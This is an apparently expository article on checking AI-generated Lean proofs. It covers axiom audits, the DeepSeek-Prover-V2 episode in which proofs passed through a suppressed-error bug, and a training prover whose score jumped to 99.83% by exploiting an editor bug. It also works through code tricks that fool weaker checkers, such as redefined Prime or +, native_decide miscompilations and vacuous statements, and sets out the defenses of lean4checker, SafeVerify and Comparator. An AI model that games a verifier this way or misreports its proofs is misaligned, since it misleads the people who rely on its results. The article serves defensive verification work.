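If Lean prints an error that the name is unknown, the environment contains no such theorem, however complete the source code looks.

A person has to judge any extra axiom, because Lean cannot check whether it is consistent with the others. Some bad axioms are obvious. *Axioms*, another chapter of the Lean manual, declares `False` as an axiom and proves 2 = 5 from it in one line. Another example in that chapter looks harmless and concerns functions that turn one list into another and work for elements of any type, such as list reversal. The axiom states that applying such a function and then changing each element gives the same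 result as changing the elements first. This is true of reversal, but Lean's standard axioms also allow a function that empties any list of natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone, which contradicts the new axiom.

Axioms can come from the problem file as well as from the prover. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, reports 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including unsound axioms. A checker that permits every axiom in the problem file would let a prover use the unsound ones to prove anything.

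A project can also automate the check. The developer writes the expected list of axioms into the file with the command `#guard_msgs`, and the build fails if the list changes, for example because an updated library has added a new axiom.

### The DeepSeek episode

In late April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from an undergraduate competition. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 that the larger one could not. The paper presented this as "skill discovery". The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the sizes of sets to natural numbers.

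Jiang (2025) started a discussion on the Lean forum, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the paper's results. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the paper's sample proofs used `apply?` and didn't seem to work. `apply?` searches the library and suggests theorems that might help. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder so the user can carry on.

Lean should have printed a warning about the placeholder. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, did not:

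1. A placeholder can carry a mark that means Lean has already reported an error about it. `apply?` set this mark without reporting anything.
2. `Cardinal.toNat` introduced a universe level that Lean could not determine. This is an error, and Lean stopped processing the theorem.
3. Lean suppressed the error message, because the message contained a placeholder with the mark.
4. Lean had stopped before the step that sends the theorem to the kernel and prints the warning about `sorry`.

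Lean gave no error or warning, but it did not store the theorem. Zhu reproduced this with a three-line "proof" of `False`. The editor showed no problem and the build succeeded. lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel, also found nothing wrong, because it had no stored proof to replay. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classed the fault as a user interface bug and not a soundness bug, since nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else.

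Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have returned an error that no theorem of that name existed. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' homework also correctly reported "Declaration not found in submission". Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, wrote that DeepSeek seemed to have relied only on a program that feeds code to Lean and returns its messages.

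The bug had little effect on DeepSeek's main results. The company had released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 school and olympiad problems, and forum users found one that depended on the bug. George Tsoukalas of PutnamBench checked the larger model's 49 proofs, and all passed. The score still fell to 47 because two of the formal statements were easier than the original problems.

DeepSeek's team later revised the paper and acknowledged that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems. They wrote that the larger model's output did not contain the pattern, but a forum user noticed that the bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from the released files and that one of the larger model's scores had dropped from 18 to 17. This suggests that the larger model had used the bug too.

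Forum users had begun asking for stricter tools in early May, well before the revision. Wieser (2025) requested an option in *Checking axioms with leanchecker* to make lean4checker reject any axiom beyond the standard ones. Mathlib had no automatic axiom check at the time either. Rute (2025) asked about this in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, and Yury Kudryashov answered that the library relied on Lean's warnings and on human review, which works well until someone deliberately tries to fool the reviewers. Kevin Buzzard added that the `apply?` trick would not have got into Mathlib, because Mathlib's automated tests reject tactics that print suggestions.

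While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found a bug in Lean 4.19.0's axiom listing. It showed no axioms for one unfinished proof of `False`, although Lean did print an error when it built the file. A clean list is therefore good evidence only if the build also succeeded.

The editor's other messages are even weaker evidence. In *Potential tactic bug*, Gittis (2025) described a prover in training whose score on miniF2F had jumped to 99.83%. All the proofs used the same bug, which made the editor display "No Goals", the usual sign that nothing remains to be proved.

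### Searching for banned words

A quicker way to look for gaps is to search the source code for `sorry` and other suspicious words. Hatfield's *zero-trust AI benchmark* (2026) used this method to test AI models on 297 open problems from *Formal Conjectures*. It rejected any proof containing one of 19 banned words, including `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, and `native_decide`. It also treated Lean's warnings as errors and listed the axioms.

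Searching the text and listing the axioms catch different things:

| What the submission contains | Search for banned words | Axiom list |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the proof itself | catches it | catches it |
| `sorry` in an imported lemma that the proof uses | misses it, unless the search covers every import | catches it |
| `apply?` where no suggestion finishes the proof | misses it, unless `apply?` is on the list | catches it |
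| a custom command that expands to a placeholder | misses it if the command builds the name indirectly | catches it |
| a comment that mentions the word "sorry" | wrongly rejects the proof | ignores it |
| an unfinished lemma that the theorem never uses | wrongly rejects the proof | ignores it |
| code that changes the meaning of `+` | catches it if the right words are on the list | misses it |

The text search misses some faulty proofs and rejects some legitimate ones because it examines what the author typed, whereas the axiom list comes from the theorems that Lean has stored. A filter that matches parts of words can even reject a comment such as "this equation admits a solution". Longer lists of banned words catch more tricks but also reject more legitimate proofs. For example, a filter that bans the commands for defining notation and tactics would reject work by Lean users who have good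 reasons to define their own.

One advantage of text search is that it can run before Lean does. Tactics are programs, so a submission can do harm while Lean is building it, and a text filter may stop a crude attempt in time. It makes sense to use the filter for this and to base the verdict on the stored theorems.

The only proof that passed Hatfield's checks was Gemini 3 Flash's solution to a problem labelled "Green's Problem 24", which took 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau replied that the formal statement was only a trivial upper bound already in the literature, and that *Formal Conjectures* had wrongly labelled it as open. Hatfield withdrew the claim. Other users objected to the name "zero-trust", because Lean code can appear to prove a theorem when it doesn't, even if it contains no banned words or extra axioms. They recommended Comparator instead.

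### Proofs by compiled evaluation

Calculation alone can settle some statements. To show that every even number above 2 and below 10,000 is the sum of two primes, a computer only has to try the possibilities:

```lean
theorem goldbach_below_10000 :
    ∀ n : ℕ, n < 10000 → 2 < n → Even n →
      ∃ p, p < n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (n - p) := by
  native_decide
```

The tactic `decide` would run this search by unfolding definitions, which is slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the search into machine code and runs it. If the answer is yes, the tactic asserts the result as an axiom. Lean names the axiom after the theorem, here something like `goldbach_below_10000._native.native_decide.ax_1`.

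Anyone who accepts this theorem trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. They also trust library developers, who can tell the compiler to replace a definition with a faster version. If the faster version ever gives a different answer, someone can use the difference to prove `False`.

An independent checker cannot confirm the calculation because it has no access to Lean's compiler. The proof term contains the claim that the program returned "yes" but not the steps that led to that answer. The checker can only reject the axiom or accept it without verification. In the discussion that Jiang started, a user reported that SafeVerify, a tool that replays proofs and allows only the standard axioms, had rejected a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

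Older versions of Lean used one general axiom for all such proofs, and the kernel called the compiler during the check. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change to a separate axiom for each calculation, which arrived in version 4.29.0. A reader can now see exactly what each axiom asserts and click on its name to find the tactic that added it.

The general axiom could also hide other axioms. A Lean user can tell the compiler to replace one function with another by proving that the two are equal. In *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (March 2025), Wieser based such a proof on a false axiom and then used `native_decide` to prove that 1 equals 2. The axiom list for that theorem showed the compiler's axiom but not the false one.

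Compiled code and the kernel have given different results several times. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, Irving (2025) wrote an expression for the largest 64-bit number. The kernel correctly evaluated it as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, but the compiled code returned 1. Combining the two results gave a proof of `False`.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used another such disagreement to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Anthropic's complete Lean version of the proof has 13 million lines. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company describes how the short version worked.

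The fault was in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a request for one byte far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The "proof" applied the function to "a truly marvelous proof", a phrase from Fermat's famous note. It used ordinary evaluation to prove that the result was empty and compiled evaluation to prove that it was not, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

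In Lean 4.33.1, the editor showed blue check marks beside the theorem. The kernel had worked correctly, since it was given an axiom and checked only what followed from it. Listing the axioms exposed the trick by showing a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, in addition to the three standard ones.

Trail of Bits found the fault while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

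Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, but the Lean Language Reference describes tactics that use compiled evaluation internally as generally trustworthy if they are written in good faith. However, a malicious author can search for a case where the compiler and the kernel give different results, so a checker of untrusted proofs should reject the axioms that compiled evaluation adds.

### An audit of released proofs

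Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, listed the axioms of 635 released miniF2F proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. They checked each prover's work against the version of Mathlib that it had been built for. The looser of their two standards allowed the compiler's axioms, and the stricter one did not:

| Prover | Proofs | Passed, compiler's axioms allowed | Passed, compiler's axioms not allowed |
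|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

None of the proofs depended on `sorry`. The eleven that failed the stricter standard were exactly the ones that used `native_decide`. Nobody can confirm these eleven with an independent checker as they stand, though that doesn't make them wrong.

DeepSeek's score was probably perfect partly because the company had already removed the one proof that relied on the `apply?` bug. Its original release had 439 proofs, one more than the audit covered. Forum users who listed the axioms of the original 439 had found no other bad proof.

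Yang and colleagues also looked at a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. The files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's own statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The Goedel-Prover-V2 paper does not make this explicit. Without proofs to audit, readers have to trust the developers' reported score.

### Rocq and Isabelle

Other proof assistants have similar checks. In Rocq, an author can end an unfinished proof with `Admitted`, which records the statement as an axiom. `Print Assumptions` then lists it with any other axioms a theorem depends on. Isabelle has a `sorry` command too, and records its use as an oracle, a source of theorems outside the kernel's rules. The command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles behind a theorem. Axioms that users have added need a separate search. *Theory Axiom_And_Assumption_Audit*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a short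 program that looks for them in a file and everything the file imports. Such a search can report an axiom that the theorem never uses.

### Assumptions that no axiom list shows

An axiom list does not include what a theorem assumes in its own statement. Here is a "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture with no `sorry` and no extra axiom:

```lean
structure SieveBound where
  estimate : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
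    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q

theorem goldbach_by_sieve (S : SieveBound) (n : ℕ)
    (hn : 2 < n) (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q :=
  S.estimate n hn hn_even
```

A structure bundles data and proofs, which are called its fields. `SieveBound` has a single field, `estimate`, which holds a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem takes a `SieveBound` as input and returns that proof, so it shows only that Goldbach's conjecture implies itself. The names make the theorem look more substantial than it is, because sieves are a standard tool for studying primes. In a real project, the field would more likely hold a proof of a difficult lemma from another paper, and its definition could be several files away from the theorem.

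Assumptions of this kind are often legitimate. Mathematicians regularly prove results that depend on an unproved conjecture, and they state the conjecture as a condition of the theorem. Some tools also encourage stating assumptions this way. In *Aristotle and axioms*, Ettinger (2026) reports that the AI prover Aristotle rejected a file that stated the assumptions of special relativity as axioms. Ettinger asks whether the only alternative is to replace every theorem B with "A implies B", where A combines all the axioms. That change would remove the physical assumptions from the axiom list, but the theorems would still depend on them.

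*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* makes such an assumption explicit. The project uses `#guard_msgs` to fix the axiom lists of all 56 declarations, and none contains `sorry` or a custom axiom. Its results still assume that an outside party truthfully reports what the players intend to do. The project puts this assumption in a separate structure named `TrustedOracle` and gives one example that satisfies it and one that does not.

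A definition can hide a gap too. Suppose a project defines `IsGoldbachSum n` as `True`, the proposition that always holds, as a placeholder for the real definition. The theorem that every even number above 2 satisfies `IsGoldbachSum` then has a one-word proof, `trivial`. A `sorry` in the definition would have put `sorryAx` in the theorem's axiom list, but `True` is an ordinary proposition and adds no axiom to it.

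*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares a research paper with the Lean project that is supposed to formalize it. An ordinary program follows each theorem's dependencies and looks for unfinished proofs. A separate step assesses whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. A program can list every hypothesis and structure field in a theorem, but the second step is needed because nothing in Lean's logic distinguishes a routine condition, such as 2 < n, from one that assumes the hard part of the proof.

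## Checking that the proof proves the statement that was set

A submission can contain a finished theorem called `goldbach`, worded exactly like Google DeepMind's statement, and still prove something else. Here one altered definition is enough:

```lean
namespace Submission

def Prime (_ : ℕ) : Prop := True

theorem _root_.goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q :=
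  ⟨1, n - 1, trivial, trivial, by omega⟩

end Submission
```

The kernel does not let a file replace Mathlib's `Prime`, so this submission adds a second definition inside a namespace. Lean prefixes names declared in a namespace with the namespace's name, so the new definition's full name is `Submission.Prime`. Under this definition, every number is prime. Between the `namespace` and `end` lines, the short name `Prime` refers to this definition instead of Mathlib's. The prefix `_root_` keeps the theorem's full name as `goldbach`. The proof writes n as 1 + (n − 1), and the tactic `omega` does the arithmetic.

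Lean accepts the theorem, and its axiom list contains nothing beyond the standard three. A careful reader would notice the definition here because it is two lines above the theorem, but in a large project it could be in any imported file.

Notation can change a statement too. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
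theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication for natural numbers, so the theorem only states that 1 times 0 is 0. Lean displays `1 + 0 = 0` even when a user prints the stored theorem.

This check is difficult because an ordinary Lean file mixes the statement, which people need to trust, with the proof, which they don't. Niels Voss made this point in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) started. Metamath Zero, a proof assistant designed to withstand dishonest authors, keeps the two in separate files. Lean users can do the same with a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. A program then compares the submission with the challenge file.

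### lean4checker

lean4checker works without a challenge file. Voss traces it to 2023, when Jannis Limperg used metaprogramming to build a proof of `False` that the axiom list did not reveal. Sebastian Ullrich suggested a program that would send the finished proofs through the kernel a second time, without running any of the tactics that might have tampered with Lean.

When Lean builds a project, it stores the declarations and proofs of each source file in a compiled `.olean` file. lean4checker replays the contents of these files through the kernel. With the `--fresh` option, it also replays the imports. Without that option, a user can save time by checking only some files and assuming that others, such as Mathlib, are correct.

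An error from lean4checker can mean that a metaprogram inserted a theorem without a kernel check, or that Lean failed to keep track of proofs it processes in parallel. A pass does not show which theorems the files contain. Mario Carneiro pointed out in the discussion of Rute's proposal that an `.olean` file could be empty and still pass. lean4checker also accepts both examples above, because their proofs are valid for the statements that Lean stored.

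lean4checker relies on the `.olean` files being well formed. According to The Lean Language Reference, an attacker could craft one with invalid pointers or data. Malicious code that runs during the build can also compromise the computer before lean4checker starts.

### SafeVerify

*SafeVerify* also compares the submission with a separate statement, which lean4checker does not do. Its developer, who goes by GasStationManager, runs a website where people submit programs together with proofs that the programs are correct.

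SafeVerify takes two `.olean` files, one from the target file, which serves as the challenge file, and one from the submission. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind (theorem or definition) and type. Definitions must also keep the same contents, except where the target has a `sorry` for the solver to fill in. Finally, it checks that the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

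This is enough to reject the false `goldbach`. Its stored type refers to `Submission.Prime`, while the target's refers to Mathlib's `Prime`. The comparison uses these full names, so it doesn't matter that the source texts match.

SafeVerify's exception for unfinished definitions also covers complete definitions that depend on them. If the target contains a complete definition g that uses an unfinished definition f, the submission can rewrite g too. Whoever writes the target file has to make sure that no definition that fixes the theorem's meaning depends on an unfinished one.

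SafeVerify also doesn't replay imports. Carneiro thought the program looked sound otherwise, but noticed that a submission could import a second file in which the attacker could put anything. That file can even contain code that runs when the checker loads it. GasStationManager's website accepts only single files, so the gap did not matter there.

This checking mattered more in September 2025, when the AI system Gauss produced a long formal proof of the strong prime number theorem, a result about how primes are distributed. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggested running lean4checker on the whole project and SafeVerify on the main theorem. Both tools require the user to build the submission first, and the documentation of *SafeVerify* suggests doing this in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

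### Comparator

Rute had asked for an officially supported checker, and in October 2025 Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, described one he was writing. In *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, Böving explained that the checker treats the challenge file as trusted and the solution file as "arbitrarily evil". It became Comparator, which Lean's developers built with feedback from the organizers of AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean's build tool now includes it as the command `lake comparator`.

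For Goldbach's conjecture, the challenge file would contain Google DeepMind's statement with its `sorry`, and the solver would supply a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. A short configuration file tells Comparator what to check. This one follows the format that *Comparator* documents for the original, standalone version:

```json
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
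    "theorem_names": ["goldbach"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The first two entries name the files. The next two list the theorems to check and the axioms a proof may use. The last one turns on the independent checker nanoda, which is used in addition to Lean's own kernel.

Comparator then works through five steps:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution in a sandbox. The build can read the computer's files, but it can write to almost nothing except the project's build folder.
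2. An exporter, also in a sandbox, converts each `.olean` file to a plain data format. Lean loads `.olean` files directly into memory and follows the pointers in them, so a crafted file could take control of the program that reads it. If that program were Comparator, the file could make it print "accepted". With a separate exporter, an attacker who takes control of it can still only pass data to Comparator.
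3. Comparator checks that each listed theorem has the same statement in both exports. This includes every definition that the statement uses, the definitions behind those, and the basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel.
4. It checks that the proofs use no axioms other than the permitted ones.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and passes the same export to any other kernels the user has chosen. All of them have to accept it.

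The false `goldbach` and the theorem with the redefined `+` both fail at step 3. A solver can still add lemmas, definitions and notation for use in the proof, because only the declarations that the statement depends on have to match.

Lean now ships with five kernels that Comparator can use: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The Lean Language Reference describes the last two as verified and lean4lean as partially verified. It advises always running `lake comparator` with `--paranoid` on a solution that might be malicious. This flag checks the proof with several of these kernels, not just the official one.

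The three tools treat faulty submissions differently:

| Fault in the submission | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| altered definition or notation in the statement | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| the theorem is missing | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| a theorem inserted without a kernel check | catches it | catches it in the main file | catches it |
| the same, in an imported file | catches it with `--fresh` | misses it | catches it |
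| a crafted `.olean` file | may be fooled | may be fooled | designed to contain it |
| a proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel | misses it | misses it | catches it if another chosen kernel rejects the proof |

### Speed and training

Comparator rechecks the Mathlib results that a proof uses. In October 2025, Böving timed it on an AI-generated solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With Mathlib already compiled, the check took 20 seconds on one processor core. Most of the time goes into building and exporting the files. The code for the comparison was 176 lines long.

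A twenty-second wait matters little for a final verdict, but during training it may leave expensive processors idle while a batch of proofs is checked. Limperg asked for an option to trust a compiled copy of Mathlib. Böving said this could be done by exporting each trusted Mathlib theorem as an axiom, adding it to the permitted list, and skipping its proof. But he did not want this in the official tool, because people would no longer know exactly what it meant for a proof to have passed.

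Rute argued that developers also need a fast checker, because otherwise they will train models against Lean's weaker messages and teach the models to exploit the difference. Voss sensibly said that any fast version should have a different name, so that people wouldn't announce that a proof had passed Comparator when it had only passed the weaker check.

### Valid proofs that the tools reject

In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, reported what happened when SafeVerify checked solutions by general-purpose coding agents. The problems came from several Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F and PutnamBench. All the solutions in the table had compiled without `sorry`:

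| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 (13%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 (13%) |

Most of the rejected solutions used `native_decide`, which adds an axiom that SafeVerify does not permit. Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally declared its own axioms, although Patel had told it not to. Patel reported no altered statements.

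So the rejection rates mainly measure how often the models broke a rule about methods. Nobody had told them to avoid `native_decide`, and many of its uses were harmless, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. At the other extreme, one solution to a Putnam problem consisted of a single `native_decide` that counted every possible case. The answer may well be right, but a Putnam contestant couldn't solve the problem that way.

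Comparator can also falsely reject a proof because of a tiny difference between the stored statements, which it requires to be identical. Eric Wieser pointed out that even the same source text can produce different terms in two files, because the names Lean generates for auxiliary declarations may differ.

A looser test would check whether the two statements are definitionally equal. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Carneiro suggested a version of this test that writes the conjecture as a definition and has the kernel check that the submitted proof has that type. This would allow some differences in how Lean fills in hidden details, but it becomes awkward when the solver also has to supply a definition.

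Definitional equality can still be too strict. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, Thomas Zhu says that the developers of ByteDance's Seed-Prover used definitional equality for their final results. Their standard header contained the line `open Classical`, which can change how Lean decides whether a condition holds inside a statement. In a few cases the resulting statement no longer matched the original, and the team inspected those proofs by hand.

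Solvers can usually repair a mismatch themselves. For example, Comparator would reject a proof of Kudryashov's version of Goldbach's conjecture as a solution to Google DeepMind's version. The solver can keep that proof as a lemma and add the few lines that derive the required statement from it. The kernel checks those lines too, so the comparison can stay strict.

### Answers that the solver supplies

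Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The challenge file then has to leave a definition open, and Comparator can check only that the solver's definition has the right name and type, passes the kernel and uses permitted axioms.

An example in the tool's documentation leaves a proposition open and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The challenge's author wants the solver to fill in `True` or `False`, but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so someone also has to inspect the answer. Joseph Myers suggested that when the answer has one obvious form, such as a particular number, the author could avoid the problem by putting the answer in the challenge file.

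### Leaderboards

PutnamBench has used SafeVerify to check some submissions on its official leaderboard. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and other provers ran on older versions of Lean, so SafeVerify's developers maintain versions of the tool that can check those provers' published proofs.

Lean's developers built a newer benchmark, lean-eval, around Comparator. *Lean Eval* specifies that a problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution, and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda must check the proof. Each problem comes as a folder. The solver writes `Submission.lean` and may add other files, but may not change `Challenge.lean`, which contains the statement, or `Solution.lean`, which connects the statement to the solver's theorem.

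People review new problems before they enter lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. The problems should be hard theorems, usually with a published informal proof, that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. The published proof and the limit on definitions make the statements easier to check. Readability and style don't affect the score.

The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automatic tests confirm that the statements compile with both, but not that they mean the same thing in both. If a Mathlib definition changed between the two versions, the same text could state two different problems. Solvers may also keep the source of an accepted proof private, in which case outsiders cannot repeat the check and have to rely on the published result.

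Comparator has spread to teaching too. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a program that marks students' Lean homework, uses it to confirm its own verdicts.

### What remains to be trusted

A Comparator user still has to trust Lean's logic, Comparator's own code and the sandbox. The standalone version uses the landrun sandbox, which had a known vulnerability. The documentation gives a longer command that blocks the vulnerability until a new version of Linux fixes it. A user can avoid relying on the sandbox by obtaining the solution already compiled, as long as it was never compiled on the checking machine.

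The user also has to trust that the chosen kernels won't all accept the same false proof. The Lean Language Reference records a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted.

Comparator's guarantee also depends on nobody having built the solution on the same machine beforehand. Its instructions require this because code that runs during the build could have changed the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who works on Erdős problems with AI, objected that authors build their own files many times while writing them. Chris Henson suggested running the check on a fresh copy of the project. Rute thought a check that broke the rule would still be worth having for an honest proof, since the attack the rule guards against is sophisticated. That seems right for authors checking their own work, but a judge who has to convince other people should use a clean machine.

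Finally, the challenge file has to state the right theorem. If its author left out `Prime q`, Comparator would accept the trivial proof.

### Who should write the challenge file?

Benchmark organizers write their own challenge files. A proof of an unsolved problem often comes with no challenge file, or with one written by the same person or AI system that wrote the proof. In late December 2025, Rute called for agreed standards for such cases. He observed that hobbyists were presenting Lean code as evidence for their proofs, that mathematicians who barely knew Lean were using AI to formalize their own work, and that AI systems were beginning to prove new theorems.

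Rute wanted the community to prepare challenge files for many open problems in advance. *Formal Conjectures* already had many of the statements, but they relied on definitions outside Mathlib, which a reader would also have to check. Myers counted more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code in the collection and argued that useful definitions should move into Mathlib. Moving them takes time, because each definition needs enough theorems to show that it is correct and usable. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was paying for more or less this work.

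Elliot Glazer wanted a simpler option for users, with a separate file for each open problem that they could paste into Lean's online editor. He also imagined a website with a single box for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would display either congratulations or the first error. Rute worried that single files would mostly suit exchanges with cranks, since a serious author should be able to share a whole project. Glazer answered that professional mathematicians were confused too. A referee for a paper that relies on Lean for a technical lemma may have no idea what to check.

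Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who most needed it, because they would believe a flattering language model instead. This is a fair objection to writing more instructions, but it applies less to challenge files, because a mathematician who receives a supposed proof can run the comparison even if the proof's author hasn't read the guidance.

Timothy Chow proposed starting with famous conjectures, because many people can examine one statement of a conjecture and use it for every attempted proof. For an ordinary lemma in a new paper, someone has to write a new statement, and an average referee would struggle to tell whether it matched the paper, even with an honest and helpful author.

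The participants also disagreed about whether a program should write the challenge files. For large AI-generated projects, Rute had proposed a tool that would extract the main theorem and its definitions from the finished work and replace the proofs with `sorry`. A person would then read the short result, and other tools would compare it with the full project. Böving called automatic extraction from an untrusted source "an easy trap for correctness", because all of Comparator's guarantees depend on the challenge file.

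These positions are compatible if somebody reads the extracted file. The Lean Language Reference allows a challenge file that people have either written or validated by hand. A statement extracted from a project will match that project, so the match is not evidence that the statement is right. Rute also suggested a safer method for theorems that are easy to state, in which someone writes the statement afresh, without copying the solution, and the solver uses the existing proof to prove it. An error in the original statement would then usually cause the new proof to fail.

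Alexeev thought misformalization was the biggest problem for authors acting in good faith. The community's existing advice page, *Did you prove it?*, covered it only briefly and did not use the term.

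## How a formal statement can miss its intended meaning

Without `Prime q`, Goldbach's conjecture has a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem goldbach_weak (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, Nat.prime_two.prime, by omega⟩
```

The proof uses p = 2 and q = n − 2. It can pass every check described so far because the mistake is in the statement. *Formal Conjectures* uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one.

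Before anyone proves a statement, Lean checks only that its names exist and its types fit. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) report in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* that the share of machine-translated statements passing this check rose from about 53% to about 76% in two years. They score meaning separately because a translation can pass the check and still have the wrong meaning.

### Statements that are too weak

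A formal statement is too weak if the intended theorem implies it but does not follow from it. `goldbach_weak` is one example. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a very similar one in ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version allowed p to be any number, so p = 1 works trivially.

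Other statements leave out part of the question. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. A 1981 problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981). The miniF2F version requires only a formula relating f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y), which is a step towards the answer.

An extra hypothesis also weakens a theorem, and in the extreme case it contains the conclusion. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of an exam problem that asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it changes by the same amount at each step. The translation lists this property among the assumptions, so the proof only has to repeat it.

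### Vacuous statements

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses can never all hold. It is then true, but it says nothing about any case. Suppose that someone formalizing Goldbach's conjecture asks for a positive even number and types `n < 2` instead of `2 < n`:

```lean
theorem goldbach_vacuous (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (hn : n < 2)
    (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
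  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hn_even
  exfalso
  omega
```

The only positive whole number below 2 is 1, which is odd, so the three assumptions contradict each other. The proof rewrites "n is even" as n = r + r, replaces the goal with `False`, and uses `omega` to derive `False` from the assumptions. It never uses the part about primes, so the same three lines would prove any other conclusion.

The kernel correctly accepts this even though nobody can prove all three assumptions, because it only checks that the proof term has the stated type.

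Real contradictions are often harder to see. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, included an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word W whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" with this hypothesis:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis requires that no number N' below N, including 0, be a period of W. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so 0 is a period of every word and no word satisfies the hypothesis. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* prints a model's proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines without using the rest of the problem. Requiring 0 < N' as well fixes the statement. Automatic tests can find some contradictions of this kind before a prover does.

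### Statements that are too strong or false

A formal statement is too strong if it implies the intended theorem but does not follow from it. Dropping a hypothesis has this effect. Goldbach's conjecture would also cover 0 and 2 without `2 < n`, and 11 without `Even n`, but none of these numbers is a sum of two primes.

A formal theorem that omits a hypothesis covers more cases than intended, though it may still be true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* groups missing hypotheses with errors that make a theorem weaker and easier to prove, such as leaving `Prime q` out of the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a ProofNet exercise about linear maps omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The exercise's claim holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, although the paper treats the missing condition as essential.

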